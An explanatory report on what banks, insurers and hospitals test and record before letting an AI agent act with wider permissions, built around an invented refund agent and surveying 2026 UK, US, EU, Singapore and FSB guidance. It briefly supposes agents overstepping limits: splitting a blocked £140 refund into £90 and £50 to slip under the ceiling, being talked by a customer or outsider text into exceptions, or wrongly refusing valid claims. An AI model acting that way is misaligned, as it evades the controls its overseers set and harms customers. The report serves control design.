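# Testing and audit requirements before widening an AI agent's permissions in regulated services

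## What it means to widen an AI agent's permissions

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to act in other systems, as well as producing text. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies can use agents to look up records, draft letters or prepare payments. An agent's permissions are the actions that its credentials and surrounding software allow it to take, on stated data and within stated limits. Widening them means any change that lets the agent take more kinds of action, larger actions, more actions, or the same actions with less staff approval. A regulated organisation may later have to justify such a change to a supervisor, an auditor or a customer who lost money because of it, so it needs to decide beforehand what to test and what evidence to keep.

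### From a request to an action

Suppose a customer writes to her bank that it has charged her the same fee twice. Software around the agent combines her message with the bank's instructions and some account data to form the prompt, which is the text given to the model. The model here is a large language model, a program trained to continue text. It may misinterpret the prompt or fail to follow it. The text it produces may include a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool, such as the one that pays refunds, and specifies an account and an amount.

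The tool call goes first to the policy layer, ordinary software between the agent and other systems that uses fixed rules to allow, block or escalate each requested action. Escalating an action means holding it and passing the case to a named person or team with the authority to decide. If the policy layer allows the call, it reaches the system of record, which for a refund is the ledger that holds customers' balances. No money moves until the ledger posts the entry. The result then goes back to the model, which may request another step. A trace records, in time order, what the agent received and requested, what the policy layer allowed, and what the agent then did.

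Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, divides an agentic system into six components: the model, the agent, its tool calls, the handoffs between agents, the trace, and the orchestration (which agents act, in what order and with what information). Han argues that governance has to cover the whole system because a financial action results from the full sequence. That seems right even for a bank with a single agent, since testing the model alone reveals little about a refund that also depends on the result of an account lookup.

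### A bank that wants its agent to pay refunds

In this invented example, a bank's agent drafts refunds, and staff check and pay each one. The bank now wants the agent to issue refunds without approval, up to a ceiling of £100 per refund and a cumulative cap of £7,500 in any 60-minute period, whenever it starts. The bank receives 2,000 requests over a ten-hour day. Of these, 300 are above £100 and would still go to staff; the other 1,700 average £35.

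If the agent paid all 1,700 requests in full, it would pay out £59,500 a day, or £5,950 in an average hour. The cap leaves room for about 26% more than that. But requests rarely arrive evenly, and in an hour with 215 ordinary requests, compared with an average of 170, the last one would exceed the cap. If the agent made wrong payments up to the cap every hour for ten hours and nobody noticed, it could pay out about £75,000.

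The refunds under the ceiling make up an action class, a group of actions with similar consequences that the bank tests and approves together. The change would cut the number of cases staff look at from 2,000 a day to 300.

### Four steps of authority

Han distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from assisting a person to acting alone. The table gives Han's entries for five areas of finance, slightly reworded, with the invented bank in the last row.

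| Area | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth management | Find information | Recommend an allocation | Carry out an approved rebalancing | Rebalance alone |
| Money-laundering checks | Retrieve evidence | Recommend what to do with a case | Close or escalate it | Monitor and act |
| Credit | Retrieve credit data | Recommend terms | Issue approved terms | Approve, deny or price |
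| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Execute and adapt |
| Settlement between agents | Match records | Propose terms | Submit the settlement | Negotiate and settle |
| Refunds (invented) | Gather the account history | Draft the refund | Issue it once staff approve | Issue it, up to £100 |

The steps in the table describe individual actions rather than whole agents. The invented bank's agent would act autonomously on a £40 refund but still only recommend a £140 one, so a description of its autonomy would need to include both.

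The bank's plan also skips the step of acting with approval. Staff currently make the payments, so the agent has never called the payment tool on a live case. Its drafts, however good, don't show whether it would fill in that call correctly or what it would do if the ledger were slow to respond. A period of acting with approval would provide some evidence of both while a person still checked every refund.

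### Widening without a new step

The four steps measure only approval, but permissions can widen in other ways. The most obvious is the amount. If the ceiling rises from £100 to £250, the agent still acts autonomously, but on more cases and with more money at risk in each. Less obviously, an agent with no cumulative cap can issue twice as many refunds because the bank has grown, without anybody deciding that it should. If refunds are capped at £7,500 an hour, somebody has to choose between raising the cap and sending more cases to staff once demand reaches it.

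Giving an agent access to new data also widens its permissions. An agent that starts to read customers' emails can act on facts it did not have before, and text written by outsiders may steer it. The risk of a new tool often depends on which other tools the agent has. A tool that corrects a customer's payout details looks clerical, and a tool that pays refunds has a £100 ceiling, but an agent with both can send money to an account that the customer never named.

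Organisations can remove a reviewer openly, as the invented bank proposes, or gradually, as when staff begin to approve drafts in batches or a manager decides that a draft left alone for an hour counts as approved. After these gradual changes, the agent still acts with approval on paper. But each one widens the agent's permissions under the definition above, because the agent takes the same actions with less approval, and each should undergo the same tests as an open change.

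An agent can also start acting differently while its permissions stay the same, for example after a new model version, an edited prompt or a change in the order of steps. In an experiment on data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, Han found that a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor who had only the refreshed model could not reproduce the earlier refusal. Any threshold has some applicants close to it, so one case can't show how often outcomes change, but it does show that a lender can change who gets a loan without changing any permissions.

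The firm may not choose when its agent changes either. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this group of firms and public bodies discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. (The Bank attaches a notice that members' views do not represent its own.) Han concludes that an organisation should reauthorise an agent whenever its model, its orchestration or the evidence it retains materially changes. A model update would leave the refund agent's ceiling and cap in place, but its test results would no longer apply because they describe the old version's behaviour.

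### Why acting takes more evidence than advising

Han gives the example of a credit agent. If the agent only summarises an applicant's file, a human reviewer makes the lending decision and can account for it. If an agent running the same model is allowed to deny the loan, the lender has to explain and defend a denial that no person made.

If a bank lets an agent issue refunds without staff review, more mistakes will reach customers even if the agent's error rate stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the agent's drafts for refunds up to £100 are wrong and that staff catch nine in ten of the errors. Of 1,700 drafts a day, 34 are wrong and about three of those reach customers. Without staff review, all 34 would, or about ten times as many. Wider permissions can also make the same error more serious. When an agent that can only draft refunds repeats itself after a timeout, it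 leaves two drafts in a queue and someone deletes one, but an agent with payment rights may pay the customer twice.

Past approvals are weaker evidence than they seem. If staff have accepted 99% of the agent's drafts, the agent may be very good, or the staff may have stopped reading them. The bank can find out which is true only by having someone independently recheck a sample of accepted drafts, or by planting known errors and counting how many staff find. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants in discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025 said the rise of agents challenged the idea of a "human in the loop". Several wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes.

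Han gives the relation between authority and evidence a formal shape. Let *A* be the authority an agent exercises in a decision, ρ(*A*) the verification that this authority requires under a given standard of evidence, and *V* the verification the organisation can still provide when an auditor asks. The "Verifiability Gap" is then

*G* = max(0, ρ(*A*) − *V*).

Widening an agent's permissions raises ρ(*A*). If the bank keeps only the records it kept for drafts, *V* does not change and a gap can open. The formula gives only the direction of the change, so the bank must use judgement to decide how many test cases it needs. Han stresses that the gap is separate from accuracy, since a bank can make a correct and fair decision that it cannot substantiate. A bank can also keep a perfect record of a bad refund, so it needs evidence both that the agent behaves well and that the bank can reconstruct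 what the agent did.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the action's value, reversibility and speed. The ceiling limits value directly, but reversibility can matter more. The bank may be able to reclaim £100 sent to the wrong customer. If a hospital agent cancels an appointment, no money moves, but the patient may lose a slot that nobody can restore. Speed determines how many errors accumulate before anyone reacts. At 1,700 refunds in ten hours, the agent would finish one about every 21 seconds. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, worries mainly about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions "at speed and scale".

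The number of people affected matters because an agent can repeat one mistake across every similar case. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises British consumer-law guidance on AI agents, under which businesses should fix problems promptly, particularly where these may affect vulnerable customers or large numbers of people. The last factor is legal effect, meaning whether the action grants, refuses or ends something to which a person has a right. In the refund example, the ceiling and the cap limit money going out but not wrongful refusals, so an agent that turned down every valid claim would stay within its £7,500 an hour. The bank has to decide separately whether the agent may close a request without paying it.

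Members of the Bank of England's consortium noted in the Bank's minutes that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can combine to cause failures, even where the underlying models differ. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) interprets the FCA's October 2026 guidance to mean that regulators will probably ask for more as autonomy grows.

Before the invented bank lets its agent make payments, it must find out which tests the law requires. It must check that the policy layer enforces the £100 and £7,500 limits whatever the model produces, and that escalated cases reach someone who can decide them in time. It needs a working rollback, which returns the agent's version, settings or permissions to an earlier approved state, and compensating actions, such as reclaiming a wrong payment, for what rollback cannot undo. It also needs a fallback process that keeps refunds moving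 while the agent is stopped, and timed incident drills in which staff detect, stop and repair a staged failure. The staff who read the agent's traces must be able to understand them. The bank needs enough test cases, including some from shadow running, where the agent decides on live cases without carrying out its decisions and the bank compares them with the staff's. Finally, someone must decide, in stages, whether to widen the agent's permissions, and be able to reverse that decision.

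### How far UK financial firms have gone

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published with the FCA on 26 October, presents their fourth joint survey on the subject. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The most common use was supporting human decisions, at 80%, while 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% reported broad autonomy, where an agent starts and executes actions with limited human involvement at the time. The shares overlap, presumably because one firm can run several agents.

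The 2% covers only broadly autonomous agents, and many more firms let an agent act within narrower limits. The refund agent would be one of these narrower agents. It would work within predefined rules, which puts it with the 46%, or perhaps with the 22%, since refunds above £100 need approval. The invented bank differs from most respondents in the kind of action its agent takes. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of respondents expected to use agents for activities such as starting payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes. If the base is the full 105, that is at most nine firms for any one of these activities. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types, and 16% of respondents used agents for automated messages to customers.

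Legal 500 points out that the respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since the 2024 survey, and that the results describe only the participating firms, not the whole sector. The agent figures also leave out the 91 firms that did not complete the full survey, which may well use agents less. Results from two Hong Kong studies, both collected in 2026, suggest that adoption figures depend heavily on which institutions are surveyed. Zhou (2026), in *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*, reports a study in which 13% of financial institutions had implemented agentic AI. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports 30% in a survey by the city's securities regulator of 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their local affiliates.

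Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that controls were stronger before deployment than after, and DIGIT reports that only around half of firms had ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Firms also knew less about bought-in systems, with 77% relying on deep technical understanding for systems they built themselves and 24% for those from third parties. A firm that does not monitor its drafting agent has no record of how often the drafts were wrong, which is the first thing it would need to argue that the agent should be allowed to make payments.

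## What regulators require and what they leave to the firm

None of the main documents on AI that financial regulators published in 2026 sets a pass mark for widening an agent's permissions, and none specifies a maximum error rate, a minimum number of test cases or an approved refund ceiling. The documents offer plenty of advice on what to consider beforehand, and the hypothetical bank needs to know how much legal weight each piece of advice carries.

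Statutes, EU regulations and the rules in a regulator's handbook are binding, and a regulator can punish a firm for breaking them. Supervisory guidance explains how a regulator expects firms to meet their duties, and a firm that departs from it should be ready to explain why. Regulators also write aids for their examiners, which give a bank some idea of the questions it will face, and they publish examples of good and bad practice at other firms. Very little of what regulators have written specifically about agents is binding.

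### The United States: an aid for examiners

American supervisors issued guidance in 2011 on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a model. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing that guidance. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

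The guidance excludes generative AI and deterministic software that only applies rules, so it covers neither a refund agent's language model nor its fixed-rule policy layer. A statistical fraud score that the agent looks up before paying would probably still count as a model. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that it will not criticise a bank for failing to comply.

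On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners specifically about agents. The title is the term that an American executive order now uses for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers systems that banks already run. It has six pillars with sixteen components, and human oversight and cybersecurity each come under two pillars. The questions in the last column below are invented examples of how an examiner might apply each pillar to the refund agent.

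| Pillar | Components | A question for the refund bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which refunds may the agent pay, and from which accounts? |
| Risk | Risk classification | What happens if it pays the wrong people all morning? |
| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What stops a payment of £140? |
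| Oversight | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting | Who would notice a rise in errors, and who answers for it? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | How do customers get refunds while the agent is off? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit | What shows that the controls still work? |

Examiners may also place each use of AI in one of four illustrative risk tiers. According to the National Law Review (2026), the factors include how serious and reversible an action is, its possible effect on customers and the bank, the system's autonomy, and the scope of its permissions. Examiners may also consider how sensitive the data is, whether the bank can explain or trace the output, and whether the model comes from a third party.

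An agent's risk depends on what it is allowed to do, not on its technical sophistication. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent allowed to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. Giving the invented bank's agent permission to pay refunds is therefore a reason to reclassify it, even though the same model has been drafting refunds for a year.

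How far up the tiers the agent would move is less clear. The lowest tier is for tools under full human control with no exposure to sensitive data. The drafting agent already reads account records, so it probably starts above that. The highest tier is for critical, partly or fully autonomous uses with a high impact on consumers or finances. A refund agent that pays up to £100 alone is clearly autonomous, but whether £7,500 an hour is a high impact depends on the bank's size and how quickly somebody would notice a fault. The National Law Review points out that the framework has no mandatory scoring formula and doesn't assign fixed controls to the tiers, so two examiners could reasonably disagree.

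The framework's language is permissive. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises it component by component, and nearly every component concerns what a bank "may" do. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what the agent is for, what it is not for, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank has to decide for itself what counts as a material change. Moving an agent from drafting to paying surely counts, but raising its payment limit from £100 to £120 might not.

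Morrison Foerster reports that, for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also test how it would detect, contain and recover from a failure. The National Law Review adds controls for agents, including limits on how fast they can act, switches that stop them, and permissions no broader than the task requires.

Both law firms stress that the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC tells examiners not to expect banks to assess themselves against it. The firms still advise banks to read it closely, which makes sense because banks must answer to examiners who have read it. State-supervised banks may be examined under a different framework, since the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued its own in September.

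### The United Kingdom: old duties and new examples

British financial firms have no AI-specific rulebook, but their binding duties apply to an agent as much as to a member of staff. The most important for the refund bank is the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules on how firms treat retail customers. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the Duty obliges firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, to tell customers what they need to know, and to help them towards their financial goals. An agent that refuses valid claims could put the bank in breach even if it never overpays.

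On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, including 20 short case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses that the examples are illustrative, create no new requirements and leave each firm to judge what is proportionate. The examples cover tools a firm buys as well as systems it builds.

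The failings are more useful to the invented bank than the successes because they are more specific. According to the National Law Review's summary (2026), some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. Others deployed tools before working out governance, so staff who saw a problem had no clear way to raise it. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) also lists firms that did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. A bank could easily make that mistake when it widens an agent's permissions, for example by continuing to measure the quality of drafts after the agent has started making payments.

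The FCA also criticised firms that accepted vendors' assurances without testing them. The habit is common, to judge by the joint survey with the Bank of England: Legal 500 reports that 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material third-party systems. (A firm can rely on a contract and still run its own tests, so the figure doesn't show how many firms did no testing.)

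Some of the good practice applies directly to agents. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) highlights stress tests before deployment, an inventory of the firm's agents, and accountability and escalation routes in place before an autonomous system goes live. Mondaq adds low-risk pilots before full deployment. None of these practices is quantified, so a bank that pilots its agent on 50 refunds and one that pilots it on 50,000 could both claim to have followed them.

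The FCA warned that firms can rely on manual checks and so miss faults in the model or in how they deployed it. As Mondaq reads the guidance, a firm whose reviewers keep having to step in should consider changing the system. This partly supports the invented bank's plan, because having a person review every refund isn't automatically safer. But it also means that the bank should find out why its staff correct drafts before it stops having them review refunds.

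The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November. In Albu's summary, firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks these create, and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". The FCA also told technology companies that some agents may need authorisation at launch, and that others may come within regulation later as they change. So a company whose agent only explains payment options could need authorisation once the agent starts making payments, however well it has tested the agent. The invented bank wouldn't have this problem with refunds because it already has permission to make payments.

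The FCA may add further requirements. It plans a framework for agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, but has published no detail. According to The Paypers, the FCA has said that agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance", which suggests that approval would lapse when its conditions no longer hold. Its chief executive told a parliamentary committee in October that the FCA was not asking Parliament for new powers over AI, according to Legal 500.

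### The FSB's triggers for human approval

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but can't bind anyone. Its consultation draft of 10 June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), carries the standard notice that the FSB's activities create no legal rights or obligations. Orrick (2026) noted that the draft was not meant as an international standard or a prescriptive approach, though the FSB strongly encouraged boards to refer to it. Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), still expected the draft to influence national supervisors.

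The FSB's final version appeared on 15 October with twelve practices. Four cover company-wide governance, and eight cover an AI system from its first assessment to its retirement. The FSB strengthened the parts on agents after the consultation. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, with more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, the intensity of oversight should depend on the importance and risk of the use and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

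Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) describes the June draft's example of such a trigger as human approval for high-risk actions, such as financial transactions above certain thresholds. The refund bank's £100 ceiling fits that description, but a refund can be risky for reasons other than its value. The bank might also want a person to approve a £30 refund to an account the customer added yesterday, or a customer's fourth refund in a week.

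The FSB's draft suggested that firms could adapt their human-resources controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped that phrase from the final version and instead warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

A manager who promotes a clerk relies on a lot that nobody tests. If the clerk has handled £50 refunds sensibly for a year, she will very likely handle £90 ones sensibly too, and she'll ask if a case looks odd. An agent's record on drafts gives much weaker grounds for the same inference, because the agent may have succeeded for reasons that don't carry over. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning from the final report that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. That warning applies to giving an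 agent a payment tool. The comparison with employees is still somewhat useful for access rights, since both a clerk and an agent should have only the permissions their job needs.

### Singapore: final guidelines, with agents still to come

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) finalised its AI risk guidelines on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. MAS calls them supervisory expectations, which carry more weight than examples. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that institutions should meet the first part from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028.

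The order of the phases is a little awkward for anyone who wants to widen an agent's permissions soon. Governance, inventories and risk assessment come first. Rigorous testing, monitoring and human control come in the second phase, which starts on 8 October, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). A Singaporean bank could therefore let an agent make payments in early 2028, before the guidelines' expectations on testing apply, although its other duties would still hold.

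MAS bases the amount of control on the consequences of poor performance and the system's autonomy, among other factors. Basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm. The Straits Times gives drafting and proofreading emails as an example. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need much stricter scrutiny. Drafting a refund falls somewhere between those uses, and letting the agent pay it calls for stricter control.

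The guidelines are least developed on agents, and MAS intends to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance would help. Meanwhile, institutions have a March 2026 toolkit written by MAS and a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* reports that the toolkit covers agentic AI and includes a 173-page operational handbook. The toolkit offers good practice from peers and has no more legal force than the FCA's case studies.

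### The European Union: when a wider use becomes a high-risk one

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding, but most of its requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Paying refunds is not on the list, so an EU bank using the same agent as the invented British bank would probably not have to meet those requirements.

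An organisation that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls a deployer, has a fairly short set of duties under Article 26:

- It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.
- It must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.
- It must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents.
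- It must keep the system's logs and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers must generally also assess how a system on the list will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Under the Act, banks meet the duty to monitor by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. The Act requires providers to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't give a figure.

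Article 25 comes closest to a rule on widening permissions. A deployer that changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, the party that develops a system or puts it on the market. So does a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, which roughly means making a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The new provider must then put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

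Suppose an insurer has an agent that answers questions about health policies, and wants it to set premiums too. Even if this takes only one more tool call, the insurer could become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, and would then have to write technical documentation and run a risk management process. A bank that raised its agent's refund limit from £100 to £10,000 would not take on these duties, because the agent's use would still not be on the list of high-risk uses.

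These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Trading algorithms: binding procedure with the firm's own numbers

The closest binding precedent, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, predates current AI agents. It sets out what EU investment firms must do before and while they let a computer place orders on a market with little or no human involvement. It would cover an AI agent that traded this way but not one that issued refunds, though the problem is much the same because in both cases software acts with real money faster than anyone can check.

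The regulation has applied since January 2018. The EU revised the parent directive in 2024, so a firm should check the current consolidated text before relying on any article. The table gives the main provisions as the EU adopted them, with invented equivalents for the refund bank.

| Duty of a trading firm | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Test before deployment and before any substantial update, away from the live system | Try the payment tool on a copy of the ledger |
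| Have a person whom senior management designates authorise the deployment | Name the executive who approves the move from drafting to paying |
| Set limits beforehand on the instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the trading venues | Set the £100 ceiling, the £7,500 cap and the types of account |
| Disable the system after a set number of repeated executions until designated staff re-enable it | Stop the agent after a set number of similar refunds |
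| Have a kill function that can cancel all unexecuted orders at once | Cancel every refund that the ledger has not posted |
| Stress-test at twice the highest volume of the past six months | Send twice the requests of the busiest period |
| Assess and validate the systems every year, with a report that senior management approves | Repeat the tests yearly, even if nobody has changed the agent |

The stress test shows what a bank can learn from such a rule. Suppose the bank's busiest hour in six months brought 215 requests for refunds under the ceiling. The equivalent test would send 430 in an hour. At £35 each, they would total £15,050, about twice the cap, so the policy layer should let 214 through and hold the other 216. A bank that tested only average hours would not see the cap take effect or learn how its staff handle 216 held cases.

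The regulation sets few numbers, but it does require real-time alerts within five seconds of the event that causes them. At the refund agent's average pace, such an alert would usually arrive before the next payment. Each firm chooses the important numbers itself, such as the maximum order value, but must do so before deployment.

The comparison with trading algorithms has limits. The kill function cancels unexecuted orders but does not reverse completed trades, and a similar control on an agent would not recover refunds already paid. Many trading algorithms also give the same output for the same input, whereas an agent built on a language model may not, so a successful test run is weaker evidence of how the agent will handle its next thousand cases. Trading algorithms work in a narrow setting, with standard order formats and venues that test whether a member's system can connect properly.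 Agents that read customers' emails have no such common setting, which makes it harder to write one rule for all of them.

### A hospital and an insurer

English hospitals have a procedure that was designed for ordinary IT systems but would suit agents fairly well. NHS England treats the clinical safety standard DCB0160 as mandatory for organisations that put health IT into use. Under the 2018 version, the organisation must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case explaining why the system is safe enough. It must apply the same process to later modifications.

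Take a hospital agent that suggests appointment changes and is about to gain the right to cancel appointments itself. The hospital would have to work out how a wrong cancellation could harm a patient, record what reduces that risk, and get the change through its safety process. The refund bank has no comparable duty to write down a full argument for its agent. But the hospital defines for itself how much clinical risk is acceptable, so even here the pass mark is local. (The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices agree some changes in advance, a procedure for manufacturers more than for hospitals.)

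The rules for British insurance distribution are much looser. The Consumer Duty applies, but TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026) points out that the boundary of regulated activity is unclear. "Arranging" an insurance contract requires authorisation, but regulators designed that concept with human intermediaries in mind. If an AI agent that explains policies starts to help customers complete a purchase, the firm has to decide for itself whether the agent is arranging contracts. TLT worries that some firms will use this freedom to work under lighter supervision than human brokers who do the same job.

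The hospital's procedure is probably the better model for a bank that wants to persuade a sceptical supervisor, because it starts with how an action could hurt somebody and works back to the evidence. An insurer subject only to the Consumer Duty could do the same, but it isn't required to document this analysis before it widens the agent's permissions.

### Whether firms need firmer rules

UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, said that regulators' expectations about human involvement in agentic AI were unclear, and that it was hard to assign liability when several agents acted in a chain. Unclear expectations don't reliably make firms cautious, because they can stop a careful bank from widening an agent's permissions while a less careful one goes ahead.

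The industry does not agree on the remedy, however. TheCityUK, a lobby group for financial and professional services, consulted its members for the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA commissioned. They wanted clarity on how existing rules apply to particular uses. Some liked the idea of non-binding scenarios, while others wanted further clarification only for clearly defined problems backed by evidence. The FCA's October case studies largely gave the first group what it wanted, but a firm can't use these illustrative examples as proof that it has done enough.

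The opposing argument is that requirements should be proportionate to risk. Respondents to MAS's consultation on its guidelines strongly supported a principles-based approach scaled to risk, The Business Times reports. Suppose a regulator allowed agents a 1% error rate. For the refund bank, that would mean 17 wrong decisions a day out of 1,700, with perhaps £595 at stake if each involved an average refund. For an agency that decides on disability benefits, 17 wrong refusals in a day could leave 17 people without the money for rent. A limit loose enough to let the bank's agent do harmless work would be indefensible at the agency.

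That is a good argument against a universal pass mark, but not against binding rules. The trading regulation requires every firm to test, set limits and name someone who approves deployment, but it lets a small firm choose small limits. A similar duty for agents that move money would remove some of the guesswork without imposing the same thresholds on every firm. It would add costs, particularly for small firms that would have to produce a validation report every year, and an agent's tasks are harder to define than a market order. The cost seems justified for payments and credit, where the actions are well defined and mistakes add up quickly, but it is harder to justify for an agent that sorts post.

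Firm-by-firm rules, whatever their force, can also miss problems that arise across many firms at once. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the FSB that practices for individual institutions are necessary but not sufficient. It cited a cryptocurrency crash in October 2025, when simultaneous selling by algorithms led to about $19.3 billion in forced liquidations within an hour and no single firm was accountable. Refund agents are unlikely to cause anything similar. But if many banks' agents run on the same model, a faulty update could affect all of them on the same day, and each bank's tests would reveal only its own share of the problem.

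For now, the hypothetical bank has to set its own pass mark. It should do so before it sees any test results. If it adopts a 2% error limit the day after its agent tests at a 1.9% error rate, a supervisor who learns of the timing will have good reason to doubt the limit.

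## Keeping policy limits outside the prompt

If the invented bank writes "never refund more than £100" in the prompt, the model reads that instruction along with the customer's message. It will usually follow the instruction, but it may misinterpret it, or a persuasive customer may get it to make an exception. If the bank puts the limit in the policy layer instead, software compares the amount in every tool call with £100 before the ledger receives the call. This check enforces the limit whatever the model outputs, provided the agent has no other route to the ledger.

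A prompt may have to carry many rules. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reprints the instructions for an airline agent in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent must list the details of any booking change and get an explicit "yes" before making it, and must refuse requests that break the policy. The paper uses this case to show how Claude Sonnet 4, then a leading model, could fail. The booking software may not catch such a failure. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the airline policy in τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor, warns twice that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules.

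The bank should still state the limit in the prompt, so that the agent can tell a customer with a £140 claim that a colleague will look at it, instead of promising a payment that the software will then hold. But the bank shouldn't count the prompt as a control.

### One £140 refund

Suppose a customer claims £140 in duplicate fees and the model produces a call to the refund tool. The policy layer then works through these steps:

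1. It checks the type of each field. The amount must be a positive whole number of pence (here 14,000), and the customer, the account and the original charge must be identifiers in the bank's format. The layer blocks a call with "about £140" in the amount field. It also blocks negative amounts, which would otherwise reduce the running total and make room under the cap.
2. It looks up the facts in the ledger: whether the charge exists, whose it is, and whether the bank has already refunded it.
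3. It finds the rules for this agent and this action, in the version currently in force.
4. It applies them. If the charge does not exist, it blocks the refund. If the charge is real, it escalates the refund because £140 is above the ceiling. It would have allowed £40.
5. It logs the outcome with the version number of the rules, and tells the model what happened.

Given the same call, ledger data and rules, the layer always produces the same outcome, so the bank can test it like any other software.

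The bank needs to consider what the layer tells the model after a refusal. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. Four of five models succeeded at more tasks when the system explained which rule a call had broken and gave a hint than when it simply refused. The system can also search for a similar call that the policy permits, which may help when a customer is changing a flight. For a £140 refund, however, the nearest permitted call is a refund of £100, and a model told only that £140 is too much may split the refund into £90 and £50. The bank can prevent this by holding the whole claim, so that the layer blocks further refunds of the same charge until staff decide.

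### Ceilings and cumulative caps

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, express both kinds of limit as formulas. Let *v*(*a*) be the size of an action *a*, such as the amount of a refund. An agent *s* may take the action without approval only if

*v*(*a*) ≤ κ(*s*),

where κ(*s*) is the agent's ceiling. Its actions must also satisfy

Σ *v*(*a*) ≤ *K*(*s*),

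where the sum covers every action from time *t* − Δ to time *t*, and *K*(*s*) is the cumulative cap. For the refund agent, κ is £100, *K* is £7,500 and Δ is 60 minutes. Neither limit depends on how confident the model is, which is useful because a model can be highly confident in a wrong answer.

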